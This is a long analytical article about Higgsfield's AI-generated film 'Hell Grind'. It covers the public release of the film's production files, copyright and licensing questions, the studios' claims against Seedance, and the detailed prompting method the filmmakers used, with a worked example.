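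This is a clear improvement on "Hell Grind", where Barlow was left wondering about Naomi Watts. But Sidley doesn't say what the fees were, how long the rights last or whether they cover other films. Those terms matter more than usual because Higgsfield has opened this film's project files to its users as well, according to Intel Capital, one of its investors. A performer who agrees to appear in one comedy may not have agreed to let users rework the scenes.

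The film has few reviews. Semafor's short notice called the writing the film's best feature and credited the human screenwriter. It found the images over-polished and at times obviously AI-generated, and singled out a scene in which a character hardly seems to mind a violent beating. Sidley, who has worked with digital effects, watched only about 10 minutes. He found the images completely believable and said he could not have identified them as AI. He still thought the film was wooden and a little silly, though he said a 15-year-old boy might disagree.

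The praise for the writing supports the idea that much of the trouble with the dialogue in "Hell Grind" came from the script, and hiring a screenwriter seems to have helped. The man who barely reacts to a beating has the same problem as the laughing orphans, which a better script would not have fixed.

### A toolmaker with two films

Higgsfield says it does not want to become a studio. In May, Mashrabov told Screen Daily, "We are not here to compete with anyone," and described the film as a way to show what the technology could and could not do. In August, de Silva told TheWrap that the company's purpose was to be a "tooling platform".

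By then the company was also presenting the films as teaching material. They make a useful contrast for students because one is full of visual effects and the other depends on the likenesses of real people. However, teaching was not prominent in the original pitch. The May press release called "Hell Grind" a signal to the entire industry and addressed it to studios and creators interested in making films at a fraction of the usual cost. Higgsfield had made the film as an advertisement and probably decided later to use it for teaching.

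De Silva's statement that Higgsfield is "not in the content creation business" is hard to take literally, since the company has produced two features, held a premiere with a celebrity cast and made earlier originals called "Arena Zero" and "Zephyr". The statement is more convincing as a description of how Higgsfield makes money. The company gives away production files that a studio would normally guard, and it also treated viewers as possible software customers in the registration form for the second episode of "Hell Grind".

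Higgsfield also stands to earn more from other people's films than from its own. Creative Bloq reports that Russell plans to make two AI features with Higgsfield's tools, and the company has good reason not to compete with its customers. A cinema release in Russia would complicate this reasoning, because Higgsfield could then earn money from audiences, as a studio does.

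## The production files Higgsfield opened in August 2026

Higgsfield opened the "Hell Grind" files on or about 6 August 2026. 爱范儿 wrote on 8 August that people had been discussing them on social media for two days. The film "The Cully Hill Boys" also went online on 6 August, so the files probably came out with it. Higgsfield's million-dollar film festival began taking entries on 10 August. A week later, the company announced its funding round and described both films as "open sourced".

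### What the project page contains

The files are on a public project page of Higgsfield's website, in the same kind of workspace that customers use for their own films. The page sorts the 115,451 records, with their prompts and reference images, into more than 100 folders numbered by scene and a separate folder of rework. 爱范儿 reported that quite a few of the prompts are in Chinese, so most English-speaking learners will need a translation tool for part of the archive.

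Higgsfield also published a skill called CINEDANCE and three documents about its methods. The skill makes an AI assistant turn a rough scene description into a finished Seedance prompt. (爱范儿 counts three skills, apparently using the word more loosely.) A copy titled *CINEDANCE V4* on a German AI site is about 33,000 characters long. It requires every finished prompt to be in English, so the Chinese prompts probably came from an earlier version or from people working without the skill.

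The records cover only generation, so the page probably can't explain why an editor cut away from a clip after two seconds.

Higgsfield Academy is older than the August release of the files, though TheWrap treats the two as a single launch. In a changelog entry from just before the festival opened, Higgsfield describes a redesign of the Academy and says it retired the old courses, but doesn't mention "Hell Grind". Higgsfield connected the Academy to the files in its funding announcement, where it said it had opened the films to speed up learning. The Academy has the lessons, the project page has the raw files, and people can use either without the other.

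People can probably view the files without an account. In October Higgsfield launched a community page where anyone can see open projects without one. When it announced Higgsfield Chat, a feature for group work, it also promised a feed that people could browse without logging in. Running a prompt requires an account and credits.

The page was still public some weeks after the release. Higgsfield's home page, *The most advanced AI video model*, marks eight projects as public, including "Hell Grind", under an invitation to see all the prompts and assets. The same version of the home page promotes Genjutsu, a video-editing tool released after 24 August. Higgsfield's log, which continues into November, has no notice that the page closed. But Higgsfield didn't announce the opening there either, so the lack of a notice is weak evidence that the page stayed open.

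### Why Higgsfield released the files

De Silva told TheWrap that Higgsfield opened the files in response to how AI companies had been selling to Hollywood, and to the gap between a great demonstration and what happens when people start using a platform themselves. He said the companies would show a studio a demonstration, then ask it to sign an exclusive deal and commit $100 million on trust. He said they had "completely overpromised and underdelivered".

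The files do help with that problem. A demonstration contains only clips that worked, so a studio can't tell whether each one took two attempts or two hundred. With the full records, a producer could find a scene similar to one in their own script, count the attempts and multiply by the current price per attempt. That would be a much better basis for a budget than Higgsfield's total for the whole film.

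Higgsfield also had commercial reasons for the release, which drew people to the software where it sells generations. The release also gave festival entrants a complete worked example a few days before submissions opened, and they had to generate their films entirely on Higgsfield. De Silva may be sincere about the studios, but the release would have made sense for Higgsfield without them.

### Whether the prompts work elsewhere

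De Silva said that people can paste a Higgsfield prompt into another company's software but will probably lose "the visual coherence, the visual fidelity from scene to scene", which he called part of Higgsfield's "magic".

Much of the loss occurs because the text is only part of what the model received. In Higgsfield's software, the name @roco_blood attaches the reference images of the wounded Roco, but in another program it is plain text with no images attached. *CINEDANCE V4* also instructs the assistant to describe each character with a few identifying details and leave the rest of the face to the reference image. Copying only the text will therefore probably produce a different face.

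The skill also leaves out the clip's length, aspect ratio, resolution and seed if the user has already chosen them in Higgsfield's menus. The seed is a number that fixes the random noise a generation starts from.

A careful user could restore most of this. ByteDance offers Seedance 2.0 through its own apps, Dreamina and CapCut, and the project page shows the reference images. The user would save the images, attach them in one of those apps, replace each @ name with the app's way of referring to an upload, and copy whatever settings the page shows. If the model, images, words and settings are the same, there is no obvious reason for Higgsfield's clip to be better.

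Some obstacles would remain. CapCut blocks reference images that contain real faces, according to *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership*. Roco's looks come from a Higgsfield employee, so the filter might reject images of him. Higgsfield also has exclusive access to at least one version of the model, the faster Seedance 2.0 Mini. *CINEDANCE V4* refers to "Higgsfield Seedance" separately from Seedance 2.0. The separate name may just be branding, or Higgsfield may change something before the prompt reaches the model.

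Moving to a rival model such as Kling or Veo would cause more problems. The skill describes lenses by their angle of view and visible effect because Seedance responds better to those descriptions than to focal lengths in millimetres, and another model may not.

Random variation affects Higgsfield's own customers just as much, so one disappointing clip from another service would prove little. A fair test would take perhaps 20 prompts from different parts of the film and run each one ten times on Higgsfield and ten times through ByteDance, with identical images and settings. Viewers who didn't know which service had produced each clip would then judge how well the characters matched. De Silva gave TheWrap no results of this kind.

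Such a test would probably find little difference between single clips. Higgsfield's advantage should be larger across a whole film, because its saved assets make it harder to attach the wrong picture when there are hundreds of clips. That convenience is a fair reason to pay for the software, but other companies can build the same thing. Higgsfield could make its prompts more portable by offering each scene as a download with its images and settings, but it has chosen not to.

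The prompts will become harder to use everywhere over time. Seedance 2.0 was still available on Higgsfield in autumn 2026, but the company was already promoting its successor, Seedance 2.5. According to Higgsfield's guide to the new model, 2.0 regenerated the entire clip for any correction, even to a face that went wrong in one frame, while 2.5 can repair just that area. Some of the film's precautions against ruined clips may therefore already be unnecessary. If ByteDance withdraws Seedance 2.0, as OpenAI did with Sora, nobody will be able to rerun the prompts on the model they were written for.

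### What "open source" means here

The "Hell Grind" release isn't open source in the software sense, which requires a licence that lets anyone use, change and redistribute the code for any purpose. On a help page about its official platforms, Higgsfield says it is "open in a different way": people can explore and recreate its projects on its website, but there is no downloadable release. On the same page, Higgsfield warns that it doesn't maintain apps or mirror sites that offer its service elsewhere, and can't guarantee what happens to prompts or payment details entered there.

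It is also unclear what people may do with the files. The funding announcement promises "complete access" but names no licence. Higgsfield's *Who owns my generations, and can I use them commercially?*, a summary of its terms of use, covers what customers make themselves. Higgsfield doesn't claim ownership of their prompts or clips and lets them sell the results. Under Higgsfield's terms, someone who rewrites a "Hell Grind" prompt and runs it would therefore own the new clip.

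The summary doesn't say whether that person could sell a film starring Roco or republish his reference images. Customers are responsible for respecting other people's copyright and likeness rights, and Higgsfield offers protection against intellectual property claims only on its Enterprise plan. Anyone planning to make money from the files should either get written permission to use the characters or use the method with new characters.

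Higgsfield's terms forbid customers to train any AI model on its service or its outputs without written permission, even a model that doesn't compete with Higgsfield. This restriction alone would rule out the open source label. The archive pairs a huge number of prompts with their results, which is the kind of data a researcher would want for training. Higgsfield itself can learn from the people who remake its scenes. Higgsfield (2026) confirmed in its summary of new terms, in force from 27 August, that it uses customers' content to improve its models. Customers can stop future use by deleting their accounts.

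The video model and Higgsfield's own software remain closed. "Source-available", a term for code that people can read but not freely reuse, would describe the release more accurately.

爱范儿 wrote that anyone with enough Seedance credits could make a one-to-one copy of the film. That is too strong, as the parts differ in how closely a user can reproduce them:

| Part of the film | How closely a user can reproduce it |
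|---|---|
| Prompts, reference images and method documents | Exactly, by copying them |
| A particular shot | Approximately, since a new run gives different gestures and camera movement |
| A character in a new scene | Approximately, with the same reference images |
| Editing, colour and sound | Only by imitating the finished film |
| Seedance and Higgsfield's software | Not at all |

An approximate remake could be cheap, though. At Seedance's list price, ten attempts at every clip would cost about $17,000. That is a small fraction of the original computing bill, much of which went on failed attempts that a remaker could avoid. This assumes that the remaker can find the right prompts among so many discarded attempts, which may take a while. Higgsfield also sells unlimited use of Seedance 2.0 for 1, 7 or 14 days to customers on its larger plans, which might lower the cost further.

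### Limits on access by country

Draft Mode for Seedance 2.5 is one of the cheaper ways to practise remaking the files. It makes a cheap 480p preview, then renders the chosen version at 1080p with the same prompt, references and seed. Higgsfield offers it everywhere except the United States, because the supplier doesn't provide that model there. Americans, who are Higgsfield's largest group of users, can still follow the film's own method, which didn't involve Draft Mode.

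Seedance 2.0 had a similar gap at first. In late March 2026 it was live in Africa, South America, the Middle East and Southeast Asia, according to CnTechPost's *ByteDance's Seedance 2.0 goes overseas after Hollywood copyright clash* (2026). The Decoder's *Bytedance rolls out Seedance 2.0 to 100+ countries* reported that ByteDance's cloud division offered it to businesses in more than 100 countries, but not in the United States. No Film School later reported that CapCut was bringing it to American users. By August, Higgsfield was advertising to large companies that they could use Seedance on dedicated computers in the United States.

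### Copyright in the prompts

American copyright law protects original writing by people, but not ideas or methods. The US Copyright Office said in March 2023 guidance that some prompts may be creative enough for protection. A "Hell Grind" prompt with staging and dialogue has a much better claim than "girl standing in a park", which Higgsfield's content lead gave TheWrap as an example of a simple prompt. Copyright still wouldn't stop anyone from using the same order of headings or way of describing a room, because those are methods.

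The bigger difficulty is that people may not have written the prompts. Claude wrote the ones for complicated scenes, and CINEDANCE automates the same job. The Copyright Office doesn't recognise a human author for text that AI wrote. Copyright may therefore cover only what people contributed, such as lines from the script. An outsider can't tell from a finished prompt which sentences people wrote.

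### Copyright in the film

The Copyright Office concluded in a January 2025 report that, with the tools then available, prompts alone don't give people enough control over the output to make them its authors. Writing detailed prompts or running them repeatedly doesn't change this. By that reasoning, the thousands of clips the film's team discarded don't establish authorship.

Jason Allen has challenged this view. He told the Office that he had used at least 624 prompts to make an image with the AI tool Midjourney. The Office refused to register the image unless he gave up any claim to the parts AI had made, and in 2024 he sued in a federal court in Colorado.

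In *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, a federal appeals court in Washington ruled in March 2025 that a work must have a human author to be copyrighted, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the appeal a year later. Stephen Thaler had named his AI system as the only author, so the judges didn't have to decide how much human work is enough.

"Hell Grind" contains far more human work than Thaler's image did. The Copyright Office accepts that people can hold copyright in how they select and arrange AI material, and in any work of their own that remains visible in the result. That should protect the edit, and the script to the extent that people wrote it, so copying the whole film would infringe. It probably doesn't protect a single six-second clip, so copying one shot might not infringe, although Higgsfield's terms could still forbid it.

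The answer may differ in other countries. In 2023, the Beijing Internet Court recognised a man's copyright in an image he had made with an AI model, because of the choices he made in his prompts and settings.

Higgsfield may never have had much power under American law to stop people from copying the individual clips or the AI-written parts of the prompts, so it may have given up little control over them by opening the files.

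### The studios' claims against Seedance

The Hollywood studios' complaint is about the Seedance 2.0 model and would exist without "Hell Grind". Soon after the model launched in China in February 2026, clips of film stars and copyrighted characters spread on social media. The Decoder reports that this led to disputes with Disney, Warner Bros. Discovery, Paramount Skydance and Netflix.

Disney sent ByteDance a cease-and-desist letter that month, accusing it of training Seedance on Disney's works without paying and of supplying the model with what amounted to a pirated library of Disney characters. A court could accept one of these claims and reject the other.

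The claim about output is easier to prove, because a court can compare a clip with the character it resembles. To prove the claim about training, a studio would need evidence of which films ByteDance copied and where. American copyright law generally doesn't apply to copying done abroad, and ByteDance could argue that training is fair use, an exception that allows some copying without permission.

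ByteDance has mainly addressed the videos its model generates. CnTechPost reports that the company described strict safeguards against videos that infringe intellectual property. Blocking a request for Darth Vader would not address a claim that ByteDance trained the model on "Star Wars".

When the overseas rollout began in March, the studios had threatened to sue, and Black Belt News Network reported that it wasn't clear whether ByteDance had resolved the dispute. The later American launch doesn't show that it had, since a company can release a product while a claim is pending. The threat was credible because Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. Discovery had already sued MiniMax, another Chinese maker of video models, in September 2025.

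The claim about output poses little risk to a learner who uses the "Hell Grind" prompts to make original characters. The claim about training could still affect that learner, because a court that upheld it might order ByteDance to withdraw Seedance from the United States or retrain it. Americans could still read the prompts but might be unable to run them on the model they were written for.

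## The filmmaking method the prompts record

Seedance 2.0 retains nothing from one clip to the next, so the "Hell Grind" team defined each recurring detail once, in images and fixed wording, and copied both into every prompt that needed them. 爱范儿 gives the fullest account of the process, having gone through the method guide in the released files.

The method starts by separating the details that change between scenes from those that last the whole film. A character picks up a weapon in one scene but keeps the same face, accent, walk and nervous habits for all 95 minutes. The team stored the lasting details in assets and used the rest of each prompt to describe the events of the shot.

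### Characters

Each main character had a fixed written description to go with the close-up and the full-length front and back views. The team cut the head off the full-length front view because the face in a whole-body picture is small and blurred, and the model could copy that blur into wide shots instead of using the close-up. According to Higgsfield's *The AI Filmmaking Pipeline*, a lesson on generating characters, the small face also comes out different from the portrait, so Seedance receives two different faces for one person. The lesson removes the head from the back view too. This loses some information about how the hair falls, so a long-haired character may need an extra line of description.

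The reference images are deliberately plain, with a grey background, flat light, visible pores and no film grain, because Seedance treats everything in the picture as part of the character. Higgsfield warns that if the reference has an orange light along the shoulders, every clip made from it will have orange edges, which would look wrong in a moonlit scene. A white background can bleed into the video and wash out the location, while a black one hides detail. Waxy skin in the reference stays waxy in the video, and a character who looks like a 3D game model also moves like one. Two reviewers still compared the finished film to a video game, so these precautions only partly worked.

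The lesson puts all the views on one sheet and gives the portrait 25 to 30% of the space, since Seedance gets the face from those pixels. One sheet also saves room, because Seedance 2.0 accepts nine images, and three characters with three images each would leave none for the location. The portrait works better slightly turned, which shows the shape of the head, and it needs a readable eye colour, a small reflection in the eyes and a face that isn't perfectly symmetrical. The lesson's sample prompt follows only some of this advice. It specifies a straight-on portrait and full-length figures with their heads, so the user has to change the angle and crop the heads afterwards.

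If a sheet has a flaw, the lesson recommends masking and repairing that spot in Photoshop, because repeatedly regenerating the whole sheet adds grime to the background and changes the face a little each time. The user then tests the sheet in Seedance, on a good location, before accepting it.

One successful clip is weak evidence that a sheet works, because results vary so much. If a fault in the sheet spoils one clip in five, a single test clip has a 20% chance of revealing it, and ten clips have an 89% chance. Ten short clips cost far less than redoing a scene already built around the character.

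The team also defined each character's voice and behaviour in writing. One description specifies a low, hoarse voice, slow speech, a London street accent and a calm, threatening tone that never gets louder. A separate paragraph covers how the character walks, moves their hands and eyes, hides stress, and behaves just before breaking down. These habits change with the situation, so a man who paces when anxious will rock, tap his fingers and gesture faster once he sits down.

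The team copied this wording unchanged into every shot, because a paraphrase could produce a different voice. Even so, two people who saw the whole film noticed a character switching between a British and an American accent.

Characters also get wet, get hurt and change clothes, and a model given one asset for all of these tends to mix them up. The team therefore made @roco for Roco's normal state, @roco_wet for Roco in the rain and @roco_blood for Roco wounded. Each transformation after he gains his powers also needed its own asset. The same place by day, at night and in rain counted as three locations. One important prop had three versions: clean, bloody in an open palm, and hidden in a fist.

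Under this rule, four characters with three states each need 12 sets of references. Higgsfield has since relaxed it. In a guide to making a game trailer, it says a different outfit can be described in the prompt if it is only needed for one storyline. A separate asset is worth making for a look that returns across the film or that a viewer would notice changing, such as a wound.

### Rooms and positions

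When a video model changes the camera angle, it may move the door, furniture and lamps, or swap two people standing at a table.

To prevent this, the team wrote a floor plan for each scene. In the plan for a training room, a round mat lies in the centre, a bench is two metres from the mat, and a door is eight metres from the mat in the far wall at frame left. Five broken dummies lie at frame right. The plan contains no people or events, and the team pasted it word for word into every shot of the scene.

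The prompts give positions by side of the frame and by distance. "Frame left" stays the same when Roco turns round, whereas "on Roco's left" changes. Frame positions still depend on the camera, so the plan also sets a line that the camera never crosses, a practice film crews call the 180-degree rule. If two people face each other and the camera moves to the other side of them, they swap sides of the frame, and the audience may lose track of who is where.

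A director can still cross the line deliberately. Higgsfield's *Seedance 2.5* (2026), a prompting guide for the newer model, includes a scene of a couple on a rocky shore, seen first from behind and then from the sea. The prompt states that the woman is on the left of the frame in the first view and on the right in the second, though the couple has not moved.

Landmarks further limit where the model can place a character. "A character stands in the room" leaves many possible positions, while "stands by the lamp, facing the door" settles both place and direction. For the reference image of a room, the team preferred a three-quarter view, which shows depth and a corner. A head-on view may be prettier but shows less of the walls beside the camera.

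Each scene also opens with a wide shot of about one second, in which everyone is already in position and nobody does anything complicated or says an important line. The team used this shot to establish the layout before the action began. Without it, the model has to place people and start moving them at the same time, and a mistake in the first moment affects the rest of the clip. One second is about 7% of a 15-second clip, or 30 cents at Seedance's list price, and an editor can cut it out.

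### Timing, acting and speech

The team divided each clip into short steps with start and end times. In a 12-second scene in the training room, the first second shows the room with one broken dummy still swinging. Between seconds 1 and 4, the door opens and two people walk to the edge of the mat. Between seconds 4 and 8, the hero looks at them before turning his head, and his jaw tightens once. He speaks in the last four seconds, and all three people's smiles falter.

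Each step should take only two or three sentences. The model can follow long general instructions about a room, but it struggles when a door has to open and a man has to turn round, change his expression and throw a punch in the same second. When a step includes too much action, characters hesitate, jump from place to place or stop.

For difficult stunts, the team started in the middle of the movement. If a man has to smash through a door, the clip opens with his punch already in motion and the wood beginning to crack. He walks to the door and raises his arm in a separate shot. Starting mid-movement is hard to combine with a quiet opening second, so the quiet second belongs at the start of the scene and the stunt in a later clip.

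One of the rules for acting is not to name emotions. "He is very angry" usually produced an exaggerated, shallow expression, so the directors described what a camera would see, such as a man's jaw tightening and relaxing twice, or his nose bleeding onto his lip without him wiping it. They also wrote down what the character wanted and was hiding. A fighter might hope to land one more blow before anyone enters, or not want others to see that he is losing control of his arm. The characters don't say these things aloud, but the team found that including them in the prompt changed the breathing, the eyes and the rhythm of the movement.

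Quiet shots need small movements too, because an instruction for everyone to stay still can freeze the picture completely. The team instead wrote that a character was straining to keep still and had not caught his breath. They also added a small event every second or two, such as a finger tapping or a brow relaxing.

All dialogue goes in the sound block. Characters may say only the words in quotation marks, and everyone else stays silent, which prevents invented lines and lips that move for no reason. The team connected two clips of a conversation by putting the end of the previous line into the first second of the new clip. This gives the actor something to respond to and makes the mouth, tone and reaction easier to match.

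Following these rules isn't enough to get good acting. The children in the flashback who laughed in unison with wide eyes were performing visible actions, but a human director would have asked each child for something different. A prompt writer can do the same, but has to think of it.

### Revising a shot

When a clip failed, the directors changed only one line of the prompt. They recorded each version, the change and the result. If someone rewrites the lighting, blocking and dialogue together and the next clip works, nobody can tell which change helped.

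Even a single change to a prompt is hard to judge because results vary randomly between runs. Two directors said that about one in six attempts gave them a usable cut. At that rate, a new version of the prompt has a one-in-six chance of working the first time even if the change made no difference. Showing by the usual statistical standards that new wording had raised the success rate from one in six to one in three would take roughly 100 runs of each version, or about $900 of video at list price for 15-second clips. Film crews are unlikely to do that for one sentence, so filmmakers' beliefs about wording rest mostly on small samples.

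After 10 to 15 failed attempts, the team's limit, directors stopped rewording the prompt and simplified the shot. Adding more restrictions at that stage usually made the model's mistakes worse. To simplify a shot, directors could give the characters less space to move in, or save a crowd of 20 background people as one asset instead of describing each person.

The limit makes sense for an ordinary shot. If one attempt in six works, 15 failures in a row happen only about 6% of the time, so a shot that fails that often probably has a deeper problem. Ten failures in a row happen about 16% of the time, which makes 15 the safer limit when money allows. But if only one attempt in 64 works, 15 straight failures happen 79% of the time, and the rule would stop most such shots early. That may still be the right choice, because a shot that difficult is expensive and a simpler version may tell the same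 story.

### A worked example

An original scene for two invented characters shows how the rules fit together. A beginner might write:

> A woman in a ferry ticket office is upset when her brother comes in from the rain and gives back his key.

The model would have to invent both faces, the room, the positions, the light and what "upset" looks like. It might produce a good clip, but the next one would probably not match. The rebuilt prompt starts with the number of people and the saved assets:

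> SCENE: Night in a small ferry ticket office. A man returns a key to his sister. Exactly two people.
>
> ASSETS: @nora in her work jacket. @teo_wet, soaked by rain. @key, one brass key. @office_night, for the room and its materials only.

Stating the number of people helps prevent duplicates. Using the wet version of Teo keeps his hair and coat wet from clip to clip, and the last phrase makes the model less likely to copy the camera angle of the reference picture.

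> FLOOR PLAN: The door is in the wall at frame left. The counter is at frame right, three metres from the door, with a lamp on it. A closed ticket window is in the far wall. The camera stays on the near side of the room, facing the far wall.
>
> FIRST FRAME: Teo stands with his back against the closed door, facing frame right, holding the key in his closed right fist. Nora stands behind the counter, facing frame left, looking at the coins she is counting.

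Teo is already inside. In the one-line version he came in, which would use up time and add a door that the model could get wrong. Every other clip of the scene can use the same floor plan, but each needs a new first frame because people move.

> CAMERA: Seconds 0 to 7, a wide view of both people from four metres away, at chest height, not moving. HARD CUT. Seconds 7 to 12, Nora from the chest up, from the same side of the room.
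>
> ACTION:
> 0–1: Both stay in place. Water drips from Teo's sleeve.
> 1–4: Teo walks three steps to the counter and stops.
> 4–7: He opens his fist over the counter, and the key drops onto the wood.
> 7–9: Nora stops counting. Her eyes go to the key, then up towards Teo, who is out of view at left.
> 9–12: She speaks, then looks back down.

Each step has one main action. The cut gives Nora's face enough space in the frame, and the audience can tell from the direction of her eyes where Teo is after he leaves the shot.

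> PHYSICS: The key lands heavily, bounces once and lies still. Wet cloth clings to Teo's arms.
>
> LIGHT: The lamp is the only source. Shadows fall away from it.
>
> SOUND: Rain falls on the roof. Coins clink until second 7. The key knocks once on the wood. Nora, in a low, dry voice, says only: "You could have posted it." Teo is silent. There is no music.
>
> PERFORMANCE: Nora wants Teo to stay but hides it. Her jaw tightens once before she speaks. Teo is still short of breath from running.
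>
> CONTINUITY: There is only one key, and it stays on the counter after it lands. Teo's clothes stay wet. The lamp stays on.

The word "upset" no longer appears, but a viewer can tell that the character is upset from the coins that stop clinking, the tight jaw and a line of dialogue that avoids the subject.

If the key floated in the first few attempts, the user would change only the physics line. After 10 to 15 failures, the user could start the clip with Teo already at the counter and the key lying on it, and have him take his hand away. This omits the drop but keeps the point of the scene. The next clip would repeat the floor plan, show Teo at the counter in its first frame and begin with the end of Nora's line.

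As an exercise, 爱范儿 suggests reversing the process by taking between 30 seconds and two minutes of any film, ignoring the plot and recording only what a viewer can verify. The student lists the people and their states, draws the room, notes each camera position, puts the actions on a timeline and describes every emotion as a movement. On a conventional set, a script supervisor writes down much of this, and the floor marks and furniture preserve the rest.

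### How the CINEDANCE skill writes a prompt

Writing all this by hand is slow, and CINEDANCE gives the job to an AI assistant. According to *CINEDANCE V4*, the assistant works through four stages and shows the user only the finished prompt.

It begins by extracting what belongs to the current shot, including the active characters, props, first visible frame and light. It deletes scene numbers, unused @ names and phrases such as "same as before", which the model can't interpret because it has no access to earlier clips. A leftover name can put a character from another scene into the picture.

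The assistant then checks the prompt for 18 likely failures. For example, the first frame might be empty, left and right might flip, or a prop might appear in the wrong hand. Wherever it finds a risk, it adds a short instruction next to the rule being protected, because the skill discourages long lists of prohibitions at the end.

In the third stage, the assistant writes the blocks in a set order. The room and the positions come before the camera, the lens comes before general style, and the light gets its own block. This order keeps important placement rules from getting lost in atmospheric prose. Before delivering the prompt, the assistant checks it against 20 questions and fixes anything that fails.

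The skill is stricter about space than the film's guide, at least as 爱范儿 describes it. Where position matters, it bans "near", "beside" and "around" and requires a distance or a point of contact instead, such as a hand on a door handle. It also treats body direction and gaze separately. A man can face the door while looking at the floor, so a prompt that mentions only one leaves the other up to the model.

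The assistant chooses the lens by what the shot contains. A tight emotional close-up gets a narrow 18-degree view from six to eight metres away, which blurs the background, while action in a large space gets an 84-degree view from about a metre away. Combining a face, a landscape and a tiny detail in one shot makes the lens drift between them, so the assistant puts them in separate shots. Otherwise it defaults to one continuous take, because people may change places at each cut.

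The skill leaves out some of the film's method. It has no block for performance, though it includes an instruction to turn psychology into visible behaviour. It has no rule about a quiet opening second, but it requires the needed characters to be in place from the first frame, and one of its examples has a cut at exactly 1.0 second. It also contains almost nothing about revision, with no instruction to change one line at a time or to give up after 15 failures.

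A bigger gap is that the skill doesn't require the assistant to reuse the previous shot's wording for the floor plan. It treats each prompt as self-contained and has the assistant map the location from the reference each time. A user who requests ten shots separately may get ten slightly different rooms, which the film's team was trying to avoid. A simple fix is to approve one floor plan and paste it into every request with an instruction not to change it.

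The 20 questions check the prompt's text, so they can catch a missing position but can't predict whether Seedance's video will match the prompt. The skill's stated aim is a prompt that works on the first generation as often as possible, but it gives no figure for how often that happens.

### How long a prompt should be

A "Hell Grind" prompt can be 3,000 to 4,000 characters long, according to 爱范儿. The Taiwanese site KOCPC, or King of Computer Media, gives an average of 3,000 for every 15 seconds but calls the unit "words" in one place and "characters" in another. The unit matters because 3,000 characters of English are only about 500 words, while 3,000 Chinese characters would take perhaps 2,000 English words to translate.

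Other advice favours much shorter prompts. OpenSkillIndex's *Higgsfield-ai-prompt-skill higgsfield-prompt*, a third-party skill for the same platform, recommends fewer than 200 words and one clear intention. It also reports a hard limit of 512 characters in Cinema Studio 2.5 and 3.0. If that is right, the longest film prompts could not have worked normally in those versions. Atlas Cloud's *Seedance 2.5 30秒間まとまりを保つプロンプト*, a guide from a company that sells access to the model, divides a prompt into subject, action, scene, style, camera and sound, and requires only the first two.

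Much of the disagreement comes from people doing different jobs. Someone making a single advert can accept whatever room the model generates, but a filmmaker may need the same room 40 times, and most of the extra words in a longer prompt describe things that have to match. Nora and Teo's 12-second scene needs more than 300 words, even with only two people and one prop.

Making a prompt longer doesn't help in itself. CINEDANCE allows a lot of detail for positions, eyes, hands and timing, but little for general beauty or for clothes that the reference image already shows. Too much description of a face can override the reference image. Higgsfield's Seedance 2.5 guide also allows a short character section when a reference already shows the character, although its shore scene uses more than 1,000 words for 15 seconds and describes both faces closely.

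In the same guide, Higgsfield concluded that the genre and lighting settings had more effect than most of the prompt text, and that changing the genre alone altered the pacing, contrast and camera work. If so, some sentences in a long prompt may have little effect, which weakens the case for writing long prompts. A user could test this by deleting one block at a time and running each version several times, preferably with the same seed.

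### How well the evidence supports the rules

The best-supported idea is to use reference images to keep appearance consistent. Higgsfield tested ten kinds of scene for its Seedance 2.5 guide and found that these images preserved a face or product across cuts more reliably than descriptions did. But it ran each kind only "a few times," published no success rates, and sells the generations. The film is also some evidence, since Barlow and JoBlo's editor both found its characters fairly consistent, though they disagreed about almost everything else.

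Hugging Face's *Character Sheets with MiniMax-H3*, a user's account of working with a rival video model, also recommends a plain reference sheet with a neutral background and even light. Higgsfield says in *How to make a cinematic AI short film with Seedance 4K* (2026) that grey beat white and black in its own testing, but it doesn't give the numbers. Grey is still a reasonable precaution, since it costs no more to generate than another colour.

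Higgsfield doesn't always follow its own rules for the sheets. In a tutorial about a pirate film, it puts the character on grey but requests a gritty 35mm look with fine grain, which the "Hell Grind" team kept out of its references. The tutorial also uses GPT Image 2 for the final clean sheet, although Higgsfield warns against using that model for people in its lesson on characters because it makes skin too sharp. Both approaches may give usable results, in which case some of these rules are matters of taste.

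Like Higgsfield, MiniMax uses labelled blocks. Its official guide for rewriting prompts has six sections, including one that defines the subjects and one that analyses what to retain. MiniMax trained the model, so it has good reason to know which format suits the model. The guide supports using clear sections but doesn't show that the order in the film's prompts is the best one.

The timeline has weaker support. Atlas Cloud says most failed Seedance 2.5 prompts describe the first three seconds well and then lose control, which a list of timed actions should prevent. Higgsfield found that a shot-by-shot breakdown worked better than one continuous description whenever a scene had more than one camera angle. Neither company published a count to support its claim.

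Higgsfield's documents conflict on negative instructions. CINEDANCE puts the desired result first and adds a prohibition only for a likely fault. According to the Seedance 2.5 guide, excluding unwanted things such as music or modern objects prevents more failures than adding more positive description. The difference may come from the model, because CINEDANCE was written for Seedance 2.0. Nora's scene uses both positive and negative instructions, with "Teo is silent" next to "No music".

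The headless body, the quiet opening second, the visible signs of emotion and the limit of 10 to 15 attempts are based mainly on the team's experience. The headless body has the clearest explanation, because a blurred face and a sharp face give the model conflicting information, and it would be the easiest to test. A user could make two versions of a sheet, one with heads on the full-length figures and one without, and generate 50 wide shots from each. People who didn't know which sheet each shot came from would then compare the faces with the portrait.

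The team had thousands of attempts to learn from, so its experience deserves some weight. But it was learning on the job and had no comparison film made without the rules. The rules may have made the film possible, but Seedance 2.0 was still unreliable, since the first 25 minutes took 64 clips for every final shot.

### What newer models change

Seedance 2.5 can generate clips of up to 30 seconds, so a 95-minute film needs at least 190 clips instead of 380, and has half as many joins where a face or a room can change. Other models on Higgsfield, including Kling 4.0 and Wan 3.0, also reach 30 seconds.

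Longer clips are more likely to contain a bad shot. Shots in the first part of "Hell Grind" averaged about six seconds, so a 30-second clip would hold five of them. If each shot had an 80% chance of coming out right, all five would come out right only about a third of the time. Longer clips are therefore much more useful when the user can repair part of one. According to Higgsfield, Seedance 2.5 can regenerate a single shot in a sequence or fix one area of the picture.

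The new limit of 50 references removes the need to fit everything into nine images. The 50 can include video clips as well as images, according to Higgsfield's guide, and Atlas Cloud puts the maximum at 30 images. Thirty images would allow three pictures of each of six characters and leave 12 for rooms and props. A portrait with its own image could be much larger than one that fills a quarter of a sheet.

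Higgsfield found that a small, well-chosen set of reference faces, props and places produced a more coherent clip than a crowded one, and recommends one reference for each thing that has to stay the same. Scenes with several characters were still the hardest to keep consistent. The filmmakers' practice of choosing one exact version of each character therefore still makes sense with 50 reference slots.

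Several newer tools, as Higgsfield describes them, do in software what the team did in words:

| Film's rule | Newer tool | What may become unnecessary |
|---|---|---|
| A quiet second to establish positions | Grok Imagine Video 1.5 continues a clip from its last frame | The quiet second in a clip that continues the previous one |
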